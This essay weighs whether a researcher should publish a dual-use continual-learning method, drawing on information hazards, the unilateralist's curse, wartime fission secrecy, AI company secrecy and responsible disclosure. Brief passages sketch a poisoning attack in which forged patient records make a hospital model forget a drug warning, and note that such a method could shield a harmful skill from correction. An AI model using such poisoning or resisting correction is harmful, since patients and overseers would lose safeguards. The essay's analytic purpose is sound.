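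Respondents were least willing to let researchers withhold the high-level idea, which is what the researcher in the invented case is thinking of withholding. They may have assumed that a paper was coming out anyway and considered only what should go into it, so their answers do not show that they would have condemned a researcher for publishing nothing. The survey also predates ChatGPT and most of the public argument about dangerous AI. The people who replied were more likely to be academics than those who did not, and their work was cited less often.

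### The objection that open work reaches armies and police

Opponents of openness can point out that a published idea reaches soldiers and police as well as critics. In 2025 Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that traced computer vision research into surveillance patents. Clark reports in *Computer vision research feeds surveillance tech as patent links spike 5×* that the team collected more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. They read 100 of the papers and 100 patents that cited them, and found that 90% of these papers and 86% of these patents extracted data about humans. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

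The researchers think the field's language hides this. According to LatestLY, Birhane told reporters that authors now routinely write "object", often meaning people. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by 404 Media, the team called computer vision "a foundational layer for a paradigm of surveillance".

The study is strong evidence that surveillance developers work on the same problems as open researchers. But its measure is broad, since a system that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian also extracts data about a human. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* lists driverless cars among the field's civilian uses. Some of the fivefold rise must also reflect the growth of computer vision itself, because the rise is in the number of papers, not their share of the field.

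The patents are much weaker evidence of what publication changed. Gross could compare inventions that had stayed secret for longer and shorter periods, but Kalluri and colleagues had no unpublished papers to compare with the published ones. A patent cites earlier work relevant to its claims, whether or not the inventor learned from it, so a company that had worked out a technique for itself might still cite a paper that described it.

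The study also describes the output of a whole field. If every computer vision researcher had stopped publishing in 1995, surveillance technology would probably have developed more slowly. Redmon's detector and its rival SSD appeared at nearly the same time, which suggests that one missing paper would have mattered much less. The team could trace the connection only because the papers and patents were public. If the same companies had relied on secret research, outsiders would have found it much harder to show how much of it dealt with watching people.

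Meta's Llama is a more direct case of military use. In November, The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report about a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of these belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* repeats a claim that ChatBIT performed about 90% as well as OpenAI's GPT-4, but the figure means little without the tests behind it. Meta rejected the allegation of military use, according to Mobile World Live.

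Meta's licence terms explicitly forbade military applications, as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* points out. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observes that such terms are hard to enforce because anyone can modify a released model for other purposes. A researcher who hopes a licence will keep armies from using published code or weights should expect the same difficulty.

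If the report is right, Meta's release gave researchers tied to the Chinese military a working model that they did not have to train. The report does not establish that the army put ChatBIT into service, or that the team needed Llama. The Chinese company Alibaba had released an open model of similar size, Qwen-14B, in September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, also doubted that anyone could keep China out, saying in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too much. His reason applies better to ideas than to trained weights, which a company can keep on its own computers.

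ChatBIT therefore gives the researcher more reason to withhold a trained model than to withhold her idea. Later users of released weights avoid the cost of training. A team with only her few sentences about the hippocampus would still have to design the method, test it and pay for the training.

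## The case for withholding

A laboratory that can afford to train its own models may gain more from a published idea than from released weights, so the case for withholding has to cover both.

### How true information does harm

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways true information can lead to harm, without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of knowledge. Four of the types of harm it lists matter for machine learning.

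An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb. A capable team can work out the details, and sometimes just knowing that somebody else has succeeded helps. In machine learning, one sentence about indexing old memories and protecting them could be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to start work. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The trained weights of a model that finds flaws in software are similar, because a criminal who obtains them can use them immediately.

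Information that is already public can still create an attention hazard, so prior publication is a weaker justification than it seems. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and pointing out the most effective ones shortens the search. A review article that singled out one neglected method for reducing forgetting in neural networks as ideal for attack drones could do harm even if every fact in it had been in print for years.

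A signalling hazard arises when people's behaviour reveals something about them. In Bostrom's example, academics avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, and important work goes undone. Able researchers might avoid studying the risks of brain-like AGI for this reason. A laboratory that regularly publishes on continual learning can also send a signal by suddenly stopping, because its rivals may guess that it has found something. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and work harder on it.

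### Which side an idea helps

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The order of arrival matters even if people eventually invent everything. Suppose a dangerous AI system would arrive in month 60 and adequate safeguards in month 66, leaving the public unprotected for six months. Publishing a paper that brings the system forward by six months and the safeguards by two would lengthen the unprotected period to ten months.

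Researchers often struggle to tell whether an idea will reduce risk or add to it. A model that keeps learning could let its developers correct a dangerous behaviour without retraining it from the beginning, but it could also develop new ones after inspectors had approved it. The researcher in the invented case would have to guess which effect would be larger in systems that nobody has built.

Even in hindsight, people disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback did more for safety or for the race to build stronger models. Safety researchers helped to develop the method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and OpenAI then used it to turn a program that predicted text into ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, has defended it as beneficial on balance. The principle is easier to apply to work with a narrower purpose, such as a tool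 that detects tampering with a model's training data. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, has tried to apply it within brain research by ranking the kinds he would like to see advance first.

### When any one person can publish

Suppose ten researchers independently have the same harmful idea. All of them want to do good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

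**1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65**

Suppose ten researchers independently decide whether to publish an idea that should be withheld, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65%. With 20 researchers, it is 88%. To cut the risk for ten researchers to 10%, each would have to reduce the chance of error to about 1%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the tendency of an act to happen more often than it should when any one of several people can do it alone. In their model, each person estimates the act's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but the act happens if the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of many estimates is usually too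 high. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason. If the act's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, there is about an even chance that at least one of four people will act.

The 65% figure depends on the ten making mistakes independently. If they had all read the same bad argument for publishing, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure would be closer to 10%. But many more than ten people may be able to think of a general machine learning method.

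Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The people involved could share what they know before anyone acts, but when the information is itself the hazard, consulting colleagues spreads it. A researcher could instead correct her estimate on her own by supposing that she is the most optimistic of everyone who could publish and asking what she would then believe. In one of their examples, where the errors are as large as the real variation between projects, a member of a group of four should act only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

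She could also keep her own opinion but let others decide, by following an existing rule, calling a vote or imagining how a vote would go. With the invented numbers, the chance that at least six of the ten would wrongly approve the harmful idea is only about one in 7,000. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when many American researchers agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines.

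A rule that lets anyone veto publication creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken person can block beneficial work. If an idea is beneficial and each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that someone will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse.

Even a vote works badly when most voters are wrong. Suppose a fashionable argument gives each of ten people a 60% chance of misjudging a beneficial idea as dangerous. If publishing required a majority vote, the group would suppress the idea about 83% of the time. If everyone acted alone, someone would almost certainly publish it.

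Bostrom and colleagues discuss the historical example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include members of the public whom the decision affects, and that people may remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right better than the ones who did damage. They accept that the unilateralist's curse may have benefited humanity on balance, by offsetting excessive deference to authority, but they suspect that scientists are now much less deferential.

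*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, draws a stronger conclusion from the same history. It argues that people who want others to hold back should point to specific harms, because a general norm of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress. One reader replied that past successes are a poor guide because new technologies increasingly have irreversible global effects. Another suggested that people should form their own views independently but decide important actions together. That seems the best advice for the researcher, since a vote adds little information if the voters have all deferred to one another.

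The unilateralist's curse is less serious where later checks catch mistakes. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, meets all three conditions. A machine learning paper goes through nothing like a clinical trial before people use it, so the researcher has less reason than the chemist to leave the decision to others.

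### How much to keep back

Tamsin Leake took the strictest position in 2024, arguing that people should keep almost all ideas about AI to private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. Leake reasoned that many more people are trying to build very powerful AI than to make it safe, and that most insights help both groups. In Leake's view, the outcome depends on which group succeeds first, so sharing an idea does harm if it gives the builders even a slight advantage. Leake also argued that warning people an idea is dangerous does not help, because it reveals that the idea is powerful. Leake admitted that no system existed for sharing research privately and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves until there was one.

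Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied that ideas which greatly help capabilities are harder to find than Leake supposed. The field has far more ideas than anyone can test, so people ignore most of them, and the valuable thing is knowing which ones work. He also thought that fear of saying something dangerous was already damaging alignment research. Another critic estimated that more than ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher into capabilities would speed that work up by less than 10%, so the by-products of safety research should matter even less. Silence would not be worth it if it halved the speed of safety research. Leake answered that reinforcement learning from human feedback had helped capabilities disproportionately, which the critic disputed.

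These replies defend safety researchers whose work might accidentally help capabilities. They offer much less support to the researcher in the invented case, whose idea is meant to make models more capable. Gao excluded direct work on capabilities from his defence, and another critic said that anyone who found a cheap improvement to training and confirmed it in experiments should reconsider publishing. Leake's position was also less absolute than it sounded. Leake accepted the publication of work on what goals an AI system should have, and said the position's main purpose was to make people think before they posted.

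Conjecture, an AI alignment company, labels each of its projects secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while a private one can circulate within a named group, such as the staff of another organisation. Each secret or private project has a document listing who has access and what they may tell others. A single coordinator knows every secret and settles doubtful cases.

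The company doesn't just trust its whole staff because small individual risks of a leak add up. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%.

Conjecture's policy covers drawing attention to published ideas as well as revealing new ones. Its examples of presumed hazards include letting outsiders know that the company uses, or is merely interested in, a published technique for training networks faster. But Conjecture also recognises that secrecy has drawbacks. It estimates that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are useful only because they help other people think.

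Conjecture said that reviewers of the policy disagreed about some of its content and presentation. One of Leake's critics independently recommended a similar arrangement, in which small groups of researchers who trust each other share work internally and consider the side effects before releasing it more widely. The policy's weak point is probably how projects stop being secret. Anyone can ask to start a secret project, and the coordinator has to justify refusing. To make a private project public, every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Each member of a ten-person project would therefore have a veto. If each had a 10% chance of misjudging a beneficial idea, the risk of blocking it would be 65%.

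A researcher working alone could still keep an access list, recording whom she has told and what they may repeat, and choose one careful person to consult as her coordinator.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, bases the decision on the kind of research. He calls knowledge "forbidden" when people consider it too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He would identify it by asking how large and imminent the harm is, how easy the knowledge is to obtain, how much skill that takes and whether anyone would notice the misuse. Most of his examples are applications, such as fake video and software that infers private traits from photographs. He thinks it is misguided to restrict foundational research, because general methods have countless purposes. On his account, the researcher could publish a general remedy for forgetting but might have to withhold a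 version tuned to track people from the air.

Hagendorff rejects the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway. He correctly points out that "will" should be "might, with a certain likelihood", and the formula for added harm is meant to account for that likelihood. He also argues that one researcher's refusal may lead others to refuse. This argument is weaker, because the research he cites includes studies of how people adopt solar panels and change their diets, and scientists competing to publish first may behave differently.

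Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, whose work Hagendorff discusses, trained a system to guess sexual orientation from photographs. They argued that withholding their findings would have denied people the chance to protect themselves and lawmakers the chance to act. Hagendorff thinks they relied too much on the tolerance of modern societies. John Leuner later repeated their study and published his results but not the source of his photographs. Hagendorff later added the qualification that the mere possibility of someone somewhere doing harm cannot be the main reason for restricting knowledge excessively.

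### What silence can still achieve

Even if a defence agency already has a researcher's idea, withholding the paper can keep the idea from others, such as the foreign laboratory that accounted for most of the harm in the invented funding example. That benefit lasts only until somebody else finds and publishes the idea, which may take months or decades.

She can also avoid confirming that an approach works, which matters if the agency is still choosing between several. As Gao points out, knowing which ideas are right is valuable, so she should probably be more careful with her test results than with her speculation.

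Even someone who trusts her own government has a reason not to help it advance faster. Bostrom argues that a country with a large military lead may make itself less safe by trying to extend it, because its discoveries leak. If it can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster will give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without increasing its lead.

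### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists faced this decision in 1939, after German chemists discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it could start a chain reaction and perhaps cause an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and feared that Germany would build a bomb. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing.

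Joliot's team published its evidence for the extra neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976) how Szilard and his colleagues tried again. The groups at Columbia University had sent their papers to a journal but asked it to delay printing them, and British physicists were willing to cooperate. At the end of March Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to Paris. Joliot's team replied that it was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported some of the work. On 22 April the team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but easily enough for a chain reaction. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive. Physicists in Göttingen had also approached the government, so the French paper was probably not the only reason for German interest.

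One team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Scientists could also break their silence privately. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed the extra neutrons in 1939 and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. The British government set up its main committee after Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum in March 1940 explaining how a small amount of uranium-235 could make a bomb, so Bostrom and colleagues give Rotblat too much credit when they say he triggered Britain's bomb project.

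Secrecy worked better once an institution organised it. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. The scheme was voluntary, and authors kept their original submission dates so that they did not lose priority. Louis Turner's paper on turning ordinary uranium into a new bomb material, submitted in May 1940, did not appear until 1946. But in June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested.

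The most consequential secret may have been a measurement of graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia found that very pure graphite would probably work. Leo Szilard wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi thought this absurd but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because of impurities or trapped air. The German programme relied on heavy water, which it had to obtain from a single plant in Norway.

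On the traditional account, Fermi's figure would have exposed Bothe's mistake, so Szilard's insistence on secrecy held back the German programme. Mark Walker disputes this in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had recognised the problem of impurities, and army officials judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much when Norwegian heavy water was available. If Walker is right, the officials would have learned less from Fermi's paper than the traditional account implies, though it might still have persuaded them that the purification was worth paying for. Germany also never committed the industrial resources a bomb required, so the secret cannot be the main reason it failed to build one.

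By 1941 the general idea of a chain reaction had been public for two years. The Americans withheld evidence that one way of achieving it would work, which could still have helped a rival government already working on the problem. The equivalent for the researcher would be to discuss protecting old memories in general terms but withhold the measurements showing which method succeeds.

The Americans' silence also alerted a Soviet physicist to their work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, who was serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the United States had a secret programme, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one. David Holloway's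 *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about the bomb in 1941, so Flerov's letter was not the government's only warning.

Flerov could draw this conclusion because many famous scientists stopped publishing at the same time. Nobody would notice if one little-known machine learning researcher did not post an idea, but a well-known laboratory may need to keep publishing ordinary work in a field to avoid drawing attention to what it has withheld. In 1940, one committee and a few journals could cover most American work on uranium. Coordination would be much harder in machine learning, where researchers can post preprints without an editor's approval.

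### When companies keep secrets

AI companies sometimes present commercial secrecy as caution. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave both competition and safety as reasons for not describing the model's design or training. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. Hagendorff warned in 2019 that a laboratory could also use withholding as marketing, by showing a supposedly dangerous result only to selected colleagues or journalists.

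Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its publication rules for commercial advantage. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report of a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", which described the design behind today's language models.

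A six-month embargo could be a sensible precaution if DeepMind used the time to study misuse. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that the company also held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that Google's model had lost a comparison would help customers and outside safety researchers, and would give a criminal very little help. Whether to publish research on a competitor's weaknesses is less clear, because an attacker might exploit them before the competitor could fix them.

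Many younger companies publish almost nothing. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues examined all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news article about the study. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many companies prefer, so it understates how much they publish.

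The reasons given in the article are commercial. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's transformer paper as a warning, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays it for them.

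Commercial secrecy makes it harder for a researcher to decide whether to publish, because a company may have had her idea for a year without telling anyone. In that case, publishing might mainly help the company's smaller rivals catch up.

A company can have good reasons to restrict a model and still be too secretive about it. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find serious security flaws, to a small group of organisations so that defenders could prepare. That precaution addressed a specific hazard. The article also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent and that companies disclose little about how they train them. The danger of one model's hacking skills does not justify withholding all of that information.

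Secrecy is hardest to justify as caution when it hides the risks themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). An evaluator might reasonably agree to leave out a training method, but a company that can also remove unwelcome findings could prevent a warning. Some Google DeepMind researchers want to be free of non-disclosure agreements so that they can discuss AI's risks in public (The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). Such agreements can stop researchers from describing a danger even when the description would not help anyone build the system.

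## Responsible disclosure when a government is one of the parties

People who find dangerous software flaws have a routine for disclosing them in stages, a middle course between silence and immediate publication. This routine suits a new machine learning training method much less well, especially if the government the researcher would tell first wants the method for itself.

### How security researchers disclose a flaw

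Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the browser's maker in private, sets a deadline for a patch, and publishes the details after users have installed it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days and publishes if they miss the deadline. If a maker releases a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can update.

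Without a deadline, makers would have little reason to pay for fixing a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing the flaw afterwards helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

Responsible disclosure, which security researchers also call coordinated disclosure, assumes that somebody can fix the flaw, that a fix exists, that the fix will reach users before attackers can do much damage, and that whoever hears about the flaw in private won't exploit it.

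### A training method has no vendor and no patch

The researcher has no vendor to notify, because her remedy for forgetting is not a flaw in anyone's product. Any harm would come from systems that other people built with it. The nearest equivalent to a vendor would be the people who have to deal with those systems, such as weapons inspectors or the safety teams at AI companies.

Whether the parties told before publication could do anything depends on the harm. Inspectors could retest a weapon that keeps learning, and if a model had learned something dangerous, an AI company could restore an earlier version. But no software patch can protect soldiers from enemy drones that adapt faster than before.

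Even a partial fix would spread slowly. A browser can update itself overnight, but governments might negotiate for years over a new inspection rule. Other teams can often reproduce a published algorithm within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a similar example from outside software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which offices, hotels and apartment buildings around the world relied on. A 90-day deadline would have achieved little in that case, and the same is true for a general training method.

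Responsible disclosure would work much better if the researcher had discovered an attack. Suppose she found that a few forged patient records could make a hospital's continually learning model forget a drug warning. The model's maker could filter out the forged records and restore the warning, so she should tell the maker first and publish later.

### When the recipient would rather keep the secret

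Governments look for software flaws too, and they can use a flaw for spying or cyberattacks only while it is unpatched. The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide what to do with each flaw it finds. "Equities" here means the interests at stake. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017.

Under the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it, and then try to agree on what to do. If they cannot, a board votes. Its members come from intelligence and defence bodies and from civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. They consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or police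 work. If they choose disclosure, the government aims to tell the maker within seven working days. If they keep the flaw secret, they review it every year. Agencies can exempt a flaw from this process if they obtained it under a confidentiality agreement with a company or a foreign partner.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not whether it had used them first. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, without saying how many it had kept.

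The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years, and told Microsoft about it only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals, many of which had not installed the patch.

Even this imperfect process would not apply to a researcher who tells an agency about an idea that could advance AI capabilities, because it covers flaws in products and systems, not research methods. No board would meet to decide whether to warn anyone, and no Commerce official would be responsible for arguing for disclosure. If she told DARPA about her remedy for forgetting, its staff would probably consider funding it.

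Telling officials about her work would not usually stop a researcher from publishing it. They can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would not normally include an idea she developed with her own money. A patent application is riskier, because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose peacetime secrecy orders much like the wartime ones that Gross studied. Signing a confidentiality agreement could also weaken her protection under export law.

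She could choose a recipient whose job is testing AI rather than using it in war, such as a civilian safety institute, but that body might pass the idea on. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the *Financial Times* reported that CAISI and the NSA would both have a crucial role in setting standards for new models. The choice is narrower in China, where, since September 2021, companies that learn of a flaw in their products have had to report it to the industry ministry within two days.

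### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

If a secret recipient can't be trusted and no patch exists, the researcher still has to decide whether publication would make misuse more or less harmful. Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors on each side. They call people who would deliberately use the knowledge to do harm "attackers" and people who would use it for protection "defenders". The right-hand column shows how each factor applies to her remedy for forgetting.

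| Factor | What it means | The remedy for forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| **For attackers** | | |
| Independent discovery | They would find the idea themselves | Likely for a large state laboratory, unlikely for a fraudster |
| Sharing | They would get it from one another | Rival armies would probably keep it to themselves |
| Receptiveness | They would read and understand the paper | State laboratories follow the field, but most criminals don't |
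| Sufficiency | The publication contains all they need | No, because they also need a model, computing power and engineers |
| Transferability | Knowledge meant for defence also helps attack | Considerable, since a method that protects useful skills could also protect a harmful one from correction |
| **For defenders** | | |
| Prior knowledge | They already know the idea or the danger | They could learn of the danger from public funding announcements, but not the method |
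| Ability to apply it | They can understand and use the paper | Good at AI companies, doubtful among weapons inspectors |
| People to find solutions | Publication brings in more defenders | Some academic safety researchers |
| Available solutions | A good defence is possible | Partly, through repeated testing and stored earlier versions |
| Cost of spreading them | Users can adopt the defence easily | Low for a company that runs its own model, high once people have downloaded it |

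If these guesses are right, publication would help a capable foreign laboratory more than it would help inspectors. A university safety group planning to test continually learning models might reasonably fill in the table differently.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect the largest gains to go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a published idea but would not have discovered it. Who is in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight mostly helps strong teams that were close to finding it. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training. In the invented funding example, the foreign laboratory was in this zone, but a funded team that already had the idea was not.

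They depart from that example by telling researchers to ignore the possibility that someone else will publish soon, and to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. In that example, the researcher's paper added 71 units of harm if nobody else would publish, but only 41 if the open community would. The larger figure is right for someone writing a rule for a conference or a laboratory. If the researcher is deciding alone and has no reason to think others will follow her, her silence prevents only 41 units.

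Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than it does when software flaws are published. They argue that AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and people can't simply stop trusting voices they know. Software that detects fake speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms.

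This reasoning is plausible, though they did not count cases. It is weaker for AI that finds software flaws, because software makers can patch them. Their framework leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, and dangers that can arise without deliberate misuse, such as military instability. The researcher cannot use it to determine whether a defence agency is an attacker or a defender, so she has to decide that herself, perhaps separately for each use.

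### Options between full publication and silence

| Option | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time for defenders to prepare | Nobody uses the time, or someone else publishes |
| Result without the method | The details, while still warning people | Rivals learn that the problem has a solution, and outsiders can't check the claim |
| Method without code | Against people who can't rebuild it | Capable laboratories write their own code |
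| Sharing with a vetted group | The content, while a few experts check it | A member leaks it or uses it |
| Cryptographic commitment | Her claim to have had the idea first | Others gain nothing from it until she reveals the idea |

Delay only helps much if someone uses the time well. In the invented example, if the funded team already had the idea, releasing the paper to everyone in month 8 instead of month 2 would reduce the added harm from 71 units to 50. But hospitals would also get the method six months later. If she only postpones the harms and benefits alike, she gains little. A delay makes more sense if she has first asked two safety groups to design tests and they expect to need about six months.

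Announcing a result without its method is enough to warn people, but not to let others correct errors. If a paper describes the method and leaves out only the code, reviewers can examine the method, but the omission would barely slow a defence contractor.

Sharing with a vetted group keeps more from the public, and it needs rules about who may tell whom, such as Conjecture's access lists. The Grover team at the University of Washington tried a mild version in 2019. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team built a model that wrote fake news so that people could study the threat. It gave the larger trained models only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. The team also found that using its detector to discard the most easily spotted articles left ones that were harder to detect. Sharing a detection tool widely may therefore help people evade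 it.

She could use a cryptographic commitment to prove that she had the idea by a certain date without revealing the idea. She would write it up, add a long random number, and run the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. She would then publish only the string. When she later released the file, anyone could check that it gives the same string. Finding a different file that gives this string is practically impossible, so she could not have written the file afterwards. The random number stops rivals from testing guesses about what the file contains.

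Scientists used a cruder method long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled string of letters, and two years later he revealed that they spelled "ut tensio, sic vis", meaning "as the extension, so the force".

A commitment does not prove that the idea works or that nobody else had it earlier. A dishonest researcher could commit to ten incompatible ideas and reveal only the one that succeeds. Other scientists may still give most of the credit to whoever published first. But a commitment reduces the pressure to publish early for fear that a rival will claim the idea, and the researcher can combine it with any of the other options.

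### The NSA's review of cryptography papers

American cryptographers tried voluntary government review around 1981. Academics had recently published public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had already discovered in secret. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, feared that open research would damage national security. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of academics and an NSA representative. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes. Authors who disagreed could take the dispute to an advisory committee, and they remained free to publish whatever the outcome.

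George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought restraints on open research were unnecessary. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his encryption device, then lifted it after his university protested.

Many authors took part in the review, and open cryptography continued to grow. But the review could go wrong. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed, but a reviewer had already passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

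The review was legally voluntary for Xerox, but a company with government contracts may find it hard to refuse. The NSA was also judging ciphers that might protect Americans from foreign spies but hinder its own spying on foreigners. It probably knew more than anyone else about which papers were dangerous, but it could not fully explain its objections without revealing what it knew. That makes it hard to say whether the scheme prevented any harm.

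The researcher would face the same difficulty if she asked a defence agency to review her idea. Unlike a team with a restricted DARPA award, she could ignore the answer. But an agency that urged her to keep quiet might be protecting either the public or its own lead.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI made a similar decision without a government reviewer. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but delayed releasing the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released a version with 124 million weights at once, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", as Shevlane and Dafoe note, although there was no vendor preparing a patch,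 as there usually is in software security.

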